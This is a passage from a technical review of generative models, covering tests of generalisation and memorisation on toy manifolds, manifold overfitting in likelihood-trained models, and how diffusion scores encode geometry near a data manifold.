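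*Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) defines a generated material as novel if it is further than some distance r from every data sample. This test fails on a well-sampled manifold. With 10,000 random training points on the unit circle, a fresh draw from the true distribution is on average about 0.0003 from the nearest one. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore reject practically every correct sample and accept only samples off the circle. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues instead ask whether a model's samples are closer to the training data than fresh draws would be.

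For fidelity, one common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to match the true distribution. Shen and colleagues use a different criterion, *coverage* at a resolution δ. A model μ covers the data distribution if, for every point y on the manifold,

μ(B(y, δ)) ≥ c · μ_data(B(y, δ)),

where B(y, δ) is the part of the manifold within distance δ of y, measured along the manifold, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on the sample size. The training points alone satisfy this down to a δ of about N^(−1/k), ignoring constants and logarithms, so coverage is evidence of generalisation only at finer resolutions. With 10,000 points this limit is 0.0001 for a curve but 0.74 for a manifold of dimension 30, so in high dimension even moderate coverage goes beyond the training set.

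Another test is to train models on separate halves of the data and check whether they agree. Guth and colleagues used this test to check their densities. One can also check whether two such models produce nearly the same image from the same starting noise.

He, Qiu and Tao (2026), in *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases*, study where new samples lie relative to the training set rather than the true distribution. They measure this using a ridge, a set along which the density of the noised training data peaks in the directions across it. When they trained a model on four points at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), its samples gathered along the square's edges. These samples were structured and did not copy the training points, but whether they are right depends on where the data came from. If the four points came from a circle of radius 1.41, a sample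 at the middle of an edge would be 0.41 away from the circle.

From here on, unqualified "generalisation" means producing samples that are new, judged against fresh draws, and that could have come from the true distribution.

### Five samplers for the circle

Suppose the true distribution is even around the unit circle and N = 10,000 training points come from it at random. Consider five samplers:

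- *Replay* returns a random training point.
- *Blur* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate to a random training point.
- *Half* draws evenly from the upper half of the circle.
- *Skew* draws from the whole circle, but from the upper half 90% of the time.
- *Chord* draws evenly from the circle 95% of the time, and otherwise from the straight line between (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

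The table uses coverage with δ = 0.001 and c = 0.1.

| Sampler | All near the circle | Right dimension and tangents | Covers the circle | Wasserstein distance from truth | New samples | Halves agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | yes | no | no | 0.01 | no | no |
| Blur | no | no | no | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| Half | yes | yes | no | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| Skew | yes | yes | yes | 0.51 | yes | yes |
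| Chord | no | not on the chord | yes | 0.03 | yes | yes |

Replay has the smallest Wasserstein distance of the five, so ranking by closeness to the true distribution would put copying first. It fails coverage only because the resolution is fine, and it would pass at δ = 0.01. The training points leave about 400 gaps longer than 0.002, and Replay gives no probability to any piece of the circle that fits inside one.

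Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, ran a similar experiment with 2,000 training points on a circle and a model that they smoothed by increasing amounts. The Wasserstein distance to fresh points was lowest at an intermediate amount, so some smoothing was better than copying. But they wanted a heavier penalty for copies, so their own score matches generated samples to training samples and penalises pairs that are too far apart or too close.

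Blur fails coverage because the circle has no area, so a distribution spread over the plane gives every arc probability 0. If we projected its samples onto the circle, they would pass every test in the table. Chen and Slepčev (2026) study this way of sampling in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, and Shen and colleagues also use it in their proofs. Chen and Slepčev show that blurring the true distribution by a small distance δ and then projecting leaves a Wasserstein error of order (k/D)δ². The factor is k/D because only k of the D noise directions run along the manifold, and projection removes the rest. Projecting requires knowing the circle, which the model isn't given.

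Skew and Half both generalise in the sense adopted above, even though Half never produces a point from the lower half of the circle. A model can therefore generalise in this sense and still be a poor model of the data.

The last column assumes that each flaw comes from the method and not from the particular training sample, so two models trained on separate halves of the data share it. Comparing their outputs then detects only Replay. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, make the same point about two models that miss the same part of the data. They also found that simple linear models, which learn only the covariance of D-dimensional Gaussian data, can agree without having learned an important direction. Suppose the data vary equally in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β times as large. The two halves give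 unrelated estimates of this direction until each has more than D/β² examples. With β = 0.5 that is 4D, and by then the two models' outputs from the same noise already overlap by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models agree because they have learned the many other directions, and a single direction hardly affects the overlap, however important it is.

### The argument from geometry to generalisation

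The claim that diffusion models generalise because they learn a manifold rests on four premises:

1. The data lie near a manifold of low dimension.
2. The trained model recovers that manifold and not merely the training points.
3. A point on the manifold is a valid sample.
4. The model reaches parts of the manifold that the training set does not contain.

Shen and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean producing samples that lie approximately on the data manifold but far from every training point. They consider such samples novel and of high quality.

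Testing the first premise requires measurements of local dimension, like those described in the previous section, at the noise levels a sampler passes through. An average over a whole dataset is not enough, because the premise could hold for sparse images but fail for textures.

Samples that look right near the training points don't show that a model has learned the true manifold, since infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite set of points. The evidence has to come from between the training points, where these surfaces differ. There one can check how far samples lie from the true manifold, and whether the model's dimension and tangent directions match it. The true manifold is known for synthetic data, but for photographs, held-out images have to stand in for it.

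The third premise is nearly true by definition if "the manifold" means the support of the data, but it could be false if the manifold is a smooth surface that continues past the data. For example, if real data fill only the upper half of a circle, the lower half lies on the same smooth curve, but every point on it is invalid. A sample can also be very near the manifold in pixel distance and still break a rule that all real data obey. Testing the premise therefore requires a criterion of validity that does not rely on distance, such as a chemical rule for molecules.

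The fourth requires coverage at a finer resolution than the training set provides. New samples alone do not show this, because Half produces unlimited new samples without such coverage.

A model can satisfy all four premises and still produce skewed frequencies, so the conclusion doesn't cover frequencies. The claim that models generalise because they learn the geometry also needs separate support. If models generalised equally well on data with no low-dimensional structure, the premises could all be true of photographs without explaining why models generalise on them.

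### Distance to the nearest training example

Researchers rarely know the true distribution, so they test these claims with indirect measures. For copying, a common measure is the one-third rule described earlier, which flags an image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Garnier-Brun and colleagues credit the rule to Yoon and colleagues (2023), and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies it to faces.

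The rule's behaviour depends on the intrinsic dimension k. The number of neighbours within distance r grows like rᵏ, so a fresh draw from the true distribution meets the condition with probability about 3^(−k). The rule would flag a third of perfect samples on the circle, but only about one in 59,000 for k = 10. In high dimension, the risk is that the rule misses suspicious images. An image half as far from one training face as from any other is suspiciously close to it, but its ratio is 0.5, so the rule does not flag it.

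Other thresholds have the same weakness if nobody compares them with fresh draws. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, reports the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than the median real image is to its nearest real neighbour. A perfect sampler would score about 50%.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, examined the standard statistical test for copying, which checks whether generated samples lie nearer to the training set than held-out real samples do. A model can fail this test without having seen the training set. They drew real data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and generated samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7. The generated samples lie closer to the centre, and therefore closer to all real points, so the test indicated copying at almost ten standard deviations.

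To fix this, they pool the training and held-out points, relabel them at random many times, and check whether the true labels give an unusual result. For the narrow Gaussian they do not (p = 0.91). They then ran several tests on 24 small image generators that reproduced essentially nothing and 4 that did copy. All the tests caught the 4 copiers, but the older test also flagged 10 of the 24. With relabelling, a statistic based on which set holds each sample's nearest neighbour still flagged 7, because an overfitted model produces samples closer to its training images than to held-out ones, even when it doesn't reproduce them. A count restricted to near-duplicates flagged none.

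### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are meant to measure sample quality and variety separately. Both usually compare features, the internal outputs of a network trained on images, rather than pixels. To compute precision, one draws a ball around each real image that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour (here k is a number of neighbours, not a dimension). *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. *Recall* is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. On the circle, precision would detect Blur and Chord, and recall would detect Half. But Replay and Skew score well on both measures, because the balls only show where samples occur.

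A single generated sample that lies far from everything else can inflate recall, because its ball is enormous and may contain much of the real data. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed this sensitivity in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, and also showed that precision and recall fail to detect when two distributions are identical. They proposed replacing the two measures with *density*, which counts how many balls around real samples contain each generated sample, and *coverage*, which is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated sample. (This coverage is a statistic of two finite samples, whereas Shen and colleagues define coverage as a guarantee.) *CADMA* (2026) argues that most measures of this type still test coverage of a shape when they are supposed to test coverage of a distribution.

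In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested twelve such measures on simple cases with known answers. In one case, which bears directly on leakage, the real data lie on a sphere and the generated data lie on a sphere of different radius. Only two of the six quality measures and one of the six variety measures behaved correctly in high dimension.

In high dimensions, two random points on a unit sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so the balls around real points have nearly that radius. A generated point on an inner sphere of radius 0.9 is about 1.35 from the real points, so it falls inside nearly all the balls even though it is off the true surface. The same measures also missed a large error in one coordinate when many other coordinates were correct. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms.

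Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to fix this in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Their version of coverage counts the generated samples in the ball around each real sample, up to k, so it responds to some errors in how often a model generates each kind of sample. They also calibrated their scores so that replacing a tenth of good samples with noise lowers the score by a tenth. On CIFAR-10 the best models scored only about 0.4, far lower than their images suggest. Salvy and colleagues state that the scores do not measure memorisation.

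### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet inception distance compares only the mean and covariance of real and generated features, so a poor sampler can get a perfect score. If the features are the two coordinates of a point on the circle, the even distribution has mean zero, variance ½ in each coordinate and no correlation. A sampler that returns only the four compass points has the same mean and covariance, so its Fréchet distance is exactly 0. The distance is also 0 for a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 0.71 in each coordinate, which almost never produces a point on the circle. Hagemann and colleagues object that in real feature spaces, which have many more dimensions, copying is also undetectable once the samples have been reduced to a mean and covariance. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* adds that reproducing images from the reference set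 can improve the score.

Comparing the distance to the training images with the distance to held-out images failed to reveal copying when Marion and Wu tried it on CIFAR-10, with networks trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images. The two distances stayed almost equal throughout training, even as the models went from generating new images to generating copies. The training and test sets are close in distribution, so anything close to one is close to the other.

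### Held-out likelihood and loss

Held-out likelihood detects copying. Replay's density along the circle is zero at any new point, so its penalty is infinite. But held-out likelihood penalises leakage only lightly. Chord's density along the circle is 95% of the true one, which lowers its average log-likelihood by 0.05. If 99% of a model's samples were rubbish and 1% were perfect, its average log-likelihood would be only 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) below that of a perfect model, whatever the number of pixels. Likelihood is also hard to define for data on a manifold, because such data have no ordinary density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that a model with a full-dimensional density inevitably becomes numerically unstable as it approaches the distribution of such data.

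For diffusion models, the usual substitute is the denoising loss on held-out images. Marion and Wu found that it reveals memorisation but tracks visual quality poorly. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that it can also miss an early drift towards the training set. They trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale faces and compared the images the networks produced from the same noise. Early in training, the images from different networks grew more alike, but they began to diverge well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. Some came to resemble faces in their own network's training set. The one-third rule flagged fewer than one sample in 1,000 at every stage. The standard practice of stopping at the lowest held-out loss therefore does not ensure that samples are as independent of the training set as fresh draws would be.

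Experiments on a known manifold avoid most of these difficulties, because researchers can directly measure how far each sample is from the manifold and from the training points. Chen and Slepčev used 40 training points on the unit circle. When they ran a diffusion sampler down to a noise variance of 0.001, its samples were scattered around the circle. When they ran it down to 0.000001, the samples lay closer to the circle but also clustered around the training points.

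## Why maximum likelihood can find the manifold and miss the distribution

Many generative models assign a density to every point of the ambient space and are trained by maximum likelihood. They include normalising flows, variational autoencoders that add Gaussian noise to their output, and *energy models*, which output the negative log-density up to an unknown constant. If the data lie on a surface with no thickness, no such density is correct. The likelihood then keeps rising as the model concentrates its probability more tightly around the surface, and this gain can outweigh large errors in how often the model generates each part of the surface.

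### Data on a line in the plane

Suppose every data point has the form (a, 0), so that the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, and a has density p(a). Let the model have density q(a) along the axis and a Gaussian spread of standard deviation s across it. Its average log-likelihood on the data is

(average of log q(a)) − log s − ½ log 2π.

The first term depends only on the density q along the axis and is highest when q = p. The second depends only on the width s and grows without limit as s shrinks to 0.

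If p is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and q is the same Gaussian shifted by 1, the error lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Dividing s by e^0.5, or about 1.65, offsets this loss. In higher dimensions, every normal direction contributes its own −log s. For 32 by 32 colour images at k = 30, there are 3,042 normal directions, so shrinking s by less than 0.02% offsets the same error.

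At any fixed width, the true density still has the highest likelihood, but a very high likelihood no longer guarantees that a model is close to the truth. That guarantee normally comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the true density to the model's. Maximising likelihood normally minimises this divergence, which is zero only for the correct model. Here, the data distribution gives the axis probability 1 and the model gives it probability 0, so the divergence is infinite for every q and every positive s.

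### The manifold overfitting theorem

Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the same thing can happen on any manifold with k smaller than D, and named it *manifold overfitting*. Choose any distribution on the manifold that has a continuous, positive density along it. There is then a sequence of models, each with an ordinary density on the ambient space, such that:

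- the models converge to the chosen distribution;
- their density grows without limit at every point of the manifold;
- their density shrinks to 0 at every point a positive distance away from it.

The proof blurs the chosen distribution with Gaussian noise and lets the noise shrink. As it does, the likelihood of the true data grows without limit, even if the chosen distribution is not the true one. The same happens for a sequence that alternates between two different distributions, so training need not settle on any distribution. The original proof required an analytic manifold, meaning one described locally by convergent power series. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues showed that a smooth manifold is enough.

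Ordinary overfitting has a different cause from manifold overfitting. As *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out, likelihood on a finite dataset is measured only at the training points, so a model can raise it by memorising them. Such a model gives held-out points a low density, whereas a model with manifold overfitting gives them a high density because they lie on the same manifold. Comparing training and held-out likelihood therefore does not reveal manifold overfitting, and more data does not remove it.

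The theorem shows that bad sequences of models exist, but it doesn't show that training follows them. In the line example, training would not follow one, because gradient ascent improves q and s separately and so moves q towards p. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real training goes wrong. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder on data that equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. It produced positive values with probability 0.53 instead of 0.7. They then trained an energy model on points from the unit circle, with the true density highest on the right. The model concentrated around the circle but put its highest density at the top.

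### Autoencoders, flows and energy models

If a variational autoencoder's decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance γ, the model has a density everywhere, even if its code has few dimensions. Here √γ corresponds to s. In *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, Dai and Wipf (2019) had already proved a version of the theorem for these models, on manifolds that flatten smoothly onto ordinary k-dimensional space. They also showed that as γ shrinks to 0, the best model reconstructs every data point perfectly, using only k dimensions of its code. Such a model can still generate samples with the wrong frequencies.

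Training may not even find the right surface. Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, proved that it does when the encoder and decoder are linear, but that this depends on how gradient descent behaves as well as on the loss. Nonlinear models often learned a surface of higher dimension that contains the true one, as a sphere contains its equator. Such a model generates points off the true surface. *Objective-Agnostic Enhancement of Molecule Properties via Multi-Stage VAE* (2023), which trains several autoencoders in sequence on molecules, also notes that a single autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover either the manifold or the density when the data are nonlinear.

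A normalising flow has as many noise coordinates as data coordinates, because its map must be invertible. To put its samples on a thin surface, it must squash the noise in every direction perpendicular to the surface, and the density rises by the same factor as the volume shrinks. The map then becomes nearly impossible to invert numerically, a fault that the 2024 survey reports in trained flows. In an energy model, the energy has to fall ever more steeply towards the surface. Samplers that follow the energy gradient become unstable, which may be why these models need tricks such as restarting from stored samples.

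Models that treat each pixel as one of 256 discrete levels avoid the problem because they assign probabilities rather than densities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, the variational autoencoders that work best on images treat pixels this way.

### Adding noise to the data

Noise gives the data a thickness, and with it a proper density. If the data on the line have noise of standard deviation σ across it, the width term in the log-likelihood changes from −log s to

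−log s − σ²/(2s²),

which is highest at s = σ. The likelihood now has a maximum, so a model can no longer offset a wrong density by becoming ever thinner. *From Core to Detail* (2026) trains normalising flows this way, with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.05 at every step. The disadvantage is that structure finer than the noise disappears. Some methods leave the noise out again when they sample. For example, *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) maximises the likelihood of a blurred model and then samples from its decoder without the blur.

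With a little noise, the likelihood gain from narrowing the model around the manifold is finite but still large. If σ = 0.01, narrowing the model from s = 1 to s = 0.01 gains about 4.1 nats in each normal direction, or about 12,500 nats over 3,042 directions. Correcting the density along the surface gains only 0.5 nats. The same holds for real images that scatter slightly around a manifold, with the width of that scatter in place of σ.

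### Learning the surface first

To fix this, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues propose training two models in turn. The first, usually an autoencoder, learns a code for each data point. The second learns the density of the codes by maximum likelihood. To generate a sample, one draws a code from the second model and decodes it. For data on the horizontal axis, the encoder turns (a, 0) into a, and the decoder puts the 0 back. The codes have the ordinary density p(a), so q = p again maximises the likelihood.

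If the decoder restores every data point exactly, decoding the true distribution of codes provably gives the true distribution of data. The codes have an ordinary density if, in addition, the encoder and decoder are smooth, the code has exactly k dimensions, and the data have a continuous, positive density along the manifold.

To test the remedy on images, they trained variational autoencoders to encode each image as 20 numbers, then fitted a second model to these codes. The table gives Fréchet inception distances (lower is better). Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

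| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 197.4 | 188.9 | 311.5 | 270.3 |
| Larger autoencoder | 184.0 | 179.1 | 300.1 | 257.8 |
| Larger autoencoder, noise added to data | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| Autoencoder and flow, trained together | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| Autoencoder first, then flow on its codes | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 |

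The last two rows use the same networks, so the gain comes from training them in turn, not from extra capacity. Adding noise to the data made almost no difference. Why training in turn helps is less certain, because the Fréchet distance also responds to leakage and cannot isolate errors in frequency along the surface.

Results for autoregressive models, which generate one coordinate after another, were mixed. A single model with added noise scored 34.7 on MNIST and 136.1 on CIFAR-10, and the two-step version scored worse, at 72.0 and 186.9. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues judged the two-step samples better by eye and called these scores unreliable. They may be right, but then the same measure is also weaker evidence where it favours their method.

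Exact restoration can be impossible for topological reasons. An encoder that gives each point of a circle a single number must cut the circle somewhere, so neighbouring points on either side of the cut get very different codes. An encoder that uses two numbers can avoid the cut, but its codes form a closed curve in the plane, so the second model has the original problem.

If both steps were trained together, the codes could adapt to the second model, but a model that learns a curve and a density on it at once can reach a high likelihood with a curve that doesn't fit the data. Suppose the model evaluates each data point at the nearest point of its curve. If the data lie on the horizontal axis and the learned curve is the vertical axis, every data point projects to the origin, where the density can be made arbitrarily high. A penalty on reconstruction error discourages this. Razavi, Mehmanchi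 and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Manifold Learning and Density Estimation Using Normalizing Flows*, use such a penalty to train a flow in one step, because they think two-step training can estimate the density poorly. Dai and Wipf, by contrast, found that training their two autoencoders jointly did not generally help.

### Adversarial and Wasserstein objectives

The generator of an adversarial network usually starts from noise with fewer dimensions than the data. Its samples then lie on a thin set by construction, and there is no density on the ambient space for training to inflate. The difficulty is that two thin sets seldom overlap. Suppose that the data lie on the horizontal axis and that the generator has the right density but on a parallel line at distance h. Four ways of comparing the two distributions give these values:

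| Objective | h = 1 | h = 0.1 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| KL divergence after adding noise (σ = 0.5) to both | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The original adversarial objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. This divergence stays at log 2, or 0.69, until the lines coincide, so its gradient is zero and the generator gets no information about which way to move.

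The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the lines move closer together. To estimate it, a Wasserstein adversarial network trains a *critic*, a function whose slope is at most 1, to give real data a higher average output than generated data. The largest difference these averages can have is the Wasserstein distance. For the parallel lines, the best critic outputs a point's vertical position (or its negative), and the difference is h.

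In practice the critic is imperfect and satisfies the limit on its slope only approximately, so the distance is hard to estimate accurately. Adversarial training is also less stable than maximum likelihood, and generators often omit whole kinds of data (mode collapse). An adversarial model can therefore also find the surface and miss the distribution, though for a different reason than a model trained by maximum likelihood.

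Some generators instead minimise the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares average similarities within and between the real and generated samples. It is easy to estimate and remains meaningful on thin sets, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that these generators are not known for good results, so handling thin data correctly is not enough to produce good samples.

### Scores at one noise level and at many

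Diffusion models compare noised distributions, as in the last row of the table. Song and Ermon added noise because they found two problems without it. The score is undefined on a manifold, and *score matching*, the standard way of learning the score, is valid only if the data's support is the whole space. Score matching minimises the average, over the data, of half the squared length of the model's score plus the sum of each component's derivative along its own coordinate.

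The line example shows how this fails. At height b above the axis, the model's score across the axis is −b/s². On the data b is 0, so this score is also 0, but its derivative is −1/s². The loss so falls without limit as s shrinks, and faster than the likelihood grows. Halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers this part of the loss from −100 to −400. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the data changes this part to −1/s² + σ²/(2s⁴), which is lowest at s = σ. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, in which Song and Ermon's loss settled only after they added noise.

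A single small noise level still leaves the frequencies hard to recover. If the data form two separate groups, the score inside each is the same however much of the data the group contains. Song and Ermon placed a fifth of the probability around (−5, −5) and the rest around (5, 5), each with standard deviation 1. They sampled by *Langevin dynamics*, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds fresh noise. Even with exact scores, the two groups came out in the wrong proportions. Halfway between the centres, each group's density is only about 10⁻¹¹ of its peak, so samples almost never cross. Adding noise of standard deviation 10 to the data raises this to 78%, and samples cross freely.

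Song and Ermon therefore trained one network on a range of noise levels and sampled by starting at the highest level and working down to the lowest. This gave the right proportions in the two-group example. The high noise levels determine how much probability each region gets before the low levels add the detail.

This training also removes the incentive behind manifold overfitting. At every positive noise level, the added noise fixes the thickness of the data, and a network that treats the data as thinner has a higher loss. A numerical difficulty remains, because the score near the surface grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. A common solution is to divide the network's output by the noise's standard deviation, so that the network need not produce huge values, and to stop sampling slightly before the noise reaches zero.

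### Latent diffusion

*Latent diffusion models* combine the two remedies. An autoencoder compresses the images, and a diffusion model then learns the distribution of the codes. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained one diffusion model on the 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10 images and another on codes of 256 numbers. They measured the squared size of the score per dimension along the sampling paths and found it much better behaved for the codes. The data's true dimension is probably below 256, so the codes may still lie on a lower-dimensional set. A model trained on the codes by likelihood could suffer from manifold overfitting again, but a diffusion model can learn such a set.

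The survey also shows that if the second model reproduces the distribution of codes exactly, the Wasserstein distance between the data and a two-step model cannot exceed the average reconstruction error. Moving each image to its reconstruction turns the data distribution into the model's, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that can do this. For photographs, the reconstruction error may be impossible to eliminate. Guth and colleagues measured thousands of dimensions around some textured images, and no smooth decoder can restore that much independent variation from 256 numbers.

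## What the score reveals near the manifold, and how much error it tolerates

Near a thin surface, the score of the noised data grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This makes the score hard to learn, but it also means the score carries a much stronger signal about where the surface lies than about how the data are distributed along it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) quantify this difference in *When Scores Learn Geometry* and suggest that diffusion models succeed because they learn the surface, even when they get the distribution wrong.

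### The log-density close to the manifold

Let the noise have standard deviation σ, so that σ² is the variance t of the earlier formulas. As before, the noised density at a point x is an average of Gaussian bumps centred at the possible clean points. A bump whose centre lies at distance r from x contributes in proportion to exp(−r²/2σ²). When σ is small, nearly all of the total therefore comes from a small patch around x*, the manifold's nearest point to x. The data density hardly changes within that patch and the manifold is almost flat, so the average reduces to a Gaussian integral. Taking the logarithm, Li and colleagues obtain

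log p(x) = −dist(x)²/(2σ²) + log p_data(x*) + H(x) − ½(D − k) log(2πσ²) + (a remainder that vanishes as σ → 0).

Here dist(x) is the distance from x to x*, p_data is the density along the manifold, and H depends on how the manifold bends. The term with D − k is the same for every x.

On the unit circle we can find H by hand. If a point is at distance r from the centre, its squared distance to the circle point at a small angle θ from x* is about (r − 1)² + rθ². Integrating exp(−rθ²/2σ²) over θ gives √(2πσ²/r), so H is −½ log r. For a point 0.3 outside the circle, H is −0.13 at every noise level, while the distance term is −4.5 when σ is 0.1 and −450 when σ is 0.01. Doubling the data density adds only log 2, or 0.69, at either noise level. A step of 1.18σ off the manifold, or 0.012 when σ is 0.01, lowers the log-density as much as halving the data density does.

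The expansion holds only if the data lie exactly on the manifold, x has a single nearest point on it, and the noise is small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature. It is therefore a poor description of the textured photographs in which Guth and colleagues measured nearly 4,096 dimensions.

### From the log-density to the score

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the corresponding expansion of the score:

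score(x) = −(x − x*)/σ² + ∇ log p_data(x*) + ∇H(x) + (terms of order σ²).

The first term pulls straight back to the manifold. The second, the density term, points along the manifold towards denser regions. Both the density term and the curvature term stay bounded as σ shrinks. Noising that also shrinks the data adds another bounded term. For the noisy point (1.2, 0) with t = 0.01, which had a score of about −20.4, the pull is −20, the curvature term is −0.42, and the density term is zero because the data are evenly spread.

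A typical noised point lies only about σ from the manifold in each normal direction, so the pull back toward the manifold is about 1/σ per direction rather than 1/σ². At σ = 0.01 this pull is still 100, while the density term might be 1 or 2.

Multiplying the score by σ² and adding x gives an estimate of x* with an error of order σ². Huang and colleagues point out that an error of δ in the score shifts this estimate by at most σ²δ. At σ = 0.01, even a score error of 100 shifts it by only 0.01. Estimating the density term is much more sensitive to error, because it requires subtracting the pull, and any error in x* is divided by σ² in that subtraction. At the same σ, an error of 0.001 in x* becomes an error of 10 in the score, several times larger than the density term itself.

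Huang and colleagues therefore train in two stages. A first network learns to approximate the projection to x* at a low noise level. They then freeze it and train a second network to learn the bounded remainder of the score. In their practical version, low-noise denoising produces a code for each data point, and a diffusion model learns the distribution of the codes. On stacked handwritten digits and on molecules, its samples were as good as or better than those of latent diffusion models that had matching architectures but used codes from a variational autoencoder. These results support the method, but they don't show that ordinary diffusion training goes through the same two stages.

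The training targets also make the density harder to learn. The network's target is (x₀ − x)/σ², where x₀ is the clean point and x is the noisy one. On a flat manifold, x determines the normal part of this target but not the tangent part, as in the dimension estimates of Yeats and colleagues. Rawal (2026), in *Rao-Blackwellized Score Matching on Manifolds*, proves that, for a given x*, the tangent part has a variance of k/σ² plus a bounded amount. On the circle at σ = 0.01, the target for the density term therefore fluctuates with a standard deviation of 100 around a value of perhaps 1. Reducing the fluctuation to 1 would require averaging about 10,000 nearby noisy examples, or about 300,000 if k is 30.

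### How accurate the score has to be

Li and colleagues turned the expansion into a theorem about accuracy. Consider the distribution that a sampler actually produces at noise level σ, and compare its score with the true one. Let E be the largest difference between the two anywhere in a bounded region around the manifold. As σ shrinks to 0:

- if E grows more slowly than 1/σ², the samples concentrate on the manifold;
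- if E shrinks to 0, the samples converge to the data distribution;
- if E stays bounded but does not shrink, the samples can converge to any distribution that has a smooth, positive density on the manifold.

The proof adds up the score error along a path between two points, which gives the error in their relative log-density. Suppose E is 5. For a point 0.3 outside the circle, the error can change the log-density relative to the circle by at most 1.5. At σ = 0.01 the distance term is −450, so the point remains extremely improbable. Between opposite points of the circle, which are 2 apart, the same error can change the relative log-density by 10, enough to make one side 22,000 times as likely as it should be relative to the other.

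Even a small error in the score can distort the frequencies badly. Suppose the true distribution is uniform around the circle and a model's density is proportional to exp(1.75 sin θ), where θ is the angle from the positive horizontal axis. This model puts 90% of its samples in the upper half, like the sampler Skew in the earlier comparison. Yet its score on the circle is wrong by at most 1.75, which is less than 2% of the typical pull at σ = 0.01.

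In 2022 Jakiw Pidstrigach had already given conditions under which samples generated with accurate scores land near the manifold, but did not establish how fast the score error may grow as the noise falls. Shen and colleagues start from the same expansion to derive finite-sample guarantees that allow the score error to grow like t^(−γ), with γ below 1.

Two features of the theorem limit what it implies about trained networks. First, E is the worst-case error over a region, whereas training minimises an average error over noised data. At σ = 0.01, noised data almost never fall 0.3 from the circle, so a network can have a low training loss and still be badly wrong there. Li and colleagues suggest that a bound on the average error might suffice, but they have not proved it. Second, E compares the true score with the score of the final samples, not with the network's output. The theorem does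 not cover how errors accumulate over the many sampling steps.

### Sampling evenly from the manifold

If the frequencies are too hard to learn, one can sample evenly from the manifold instead. Li and colleagues do this with *tempered score* Langevin dynamics, which multiplies the score in ordinary Langevin dynamics by σ^α, for some α between 0 and 2, and leaves the fresh noise unchanged.

The change multiplies the whole log-density by σ^α. With α = 1 and σ = 0.01, the distance term for a point 0.3 off the circle goes from −450 to −4.5, and the advantage of a region twice as likely goes from 0.69 to 0.007. As σ shrinks, the distance term still grows without limit, while the density term vanishes. Li and colleagues prove that the samples then spread evenly over the manifold, even if the score error grows, provided the error grows more slowly than 1/σ² and α is large enough. For example, an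 error that grows like 1/σ needs an α above 1. For learned scores that are not the gradient of any function, the proof also assumes a particular form for the distribution that the dynamics settle into.

At any fixed noise level, the method widens the samples' spread around the manifold from σ to σ^(1−α/2), or from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example. Sampling the manifold evenly is also a different goal from matching the data, since it replaces the true frequencies as well as the mistaken ones.

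Li and colleagues tested the method on a circle and on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with data spread unevenly around each. They trained a small transformer on noise levels from 0.01 to 50, then ran 10,000 points for 10,000 steps of Langevin dynamics at σ = 0.01. Ordinary dynamics converged to a distribution clearly different from that of the data, even though curves in the plane are among the easiest cases. Tempered dynamics spread the points evenly around each curve.

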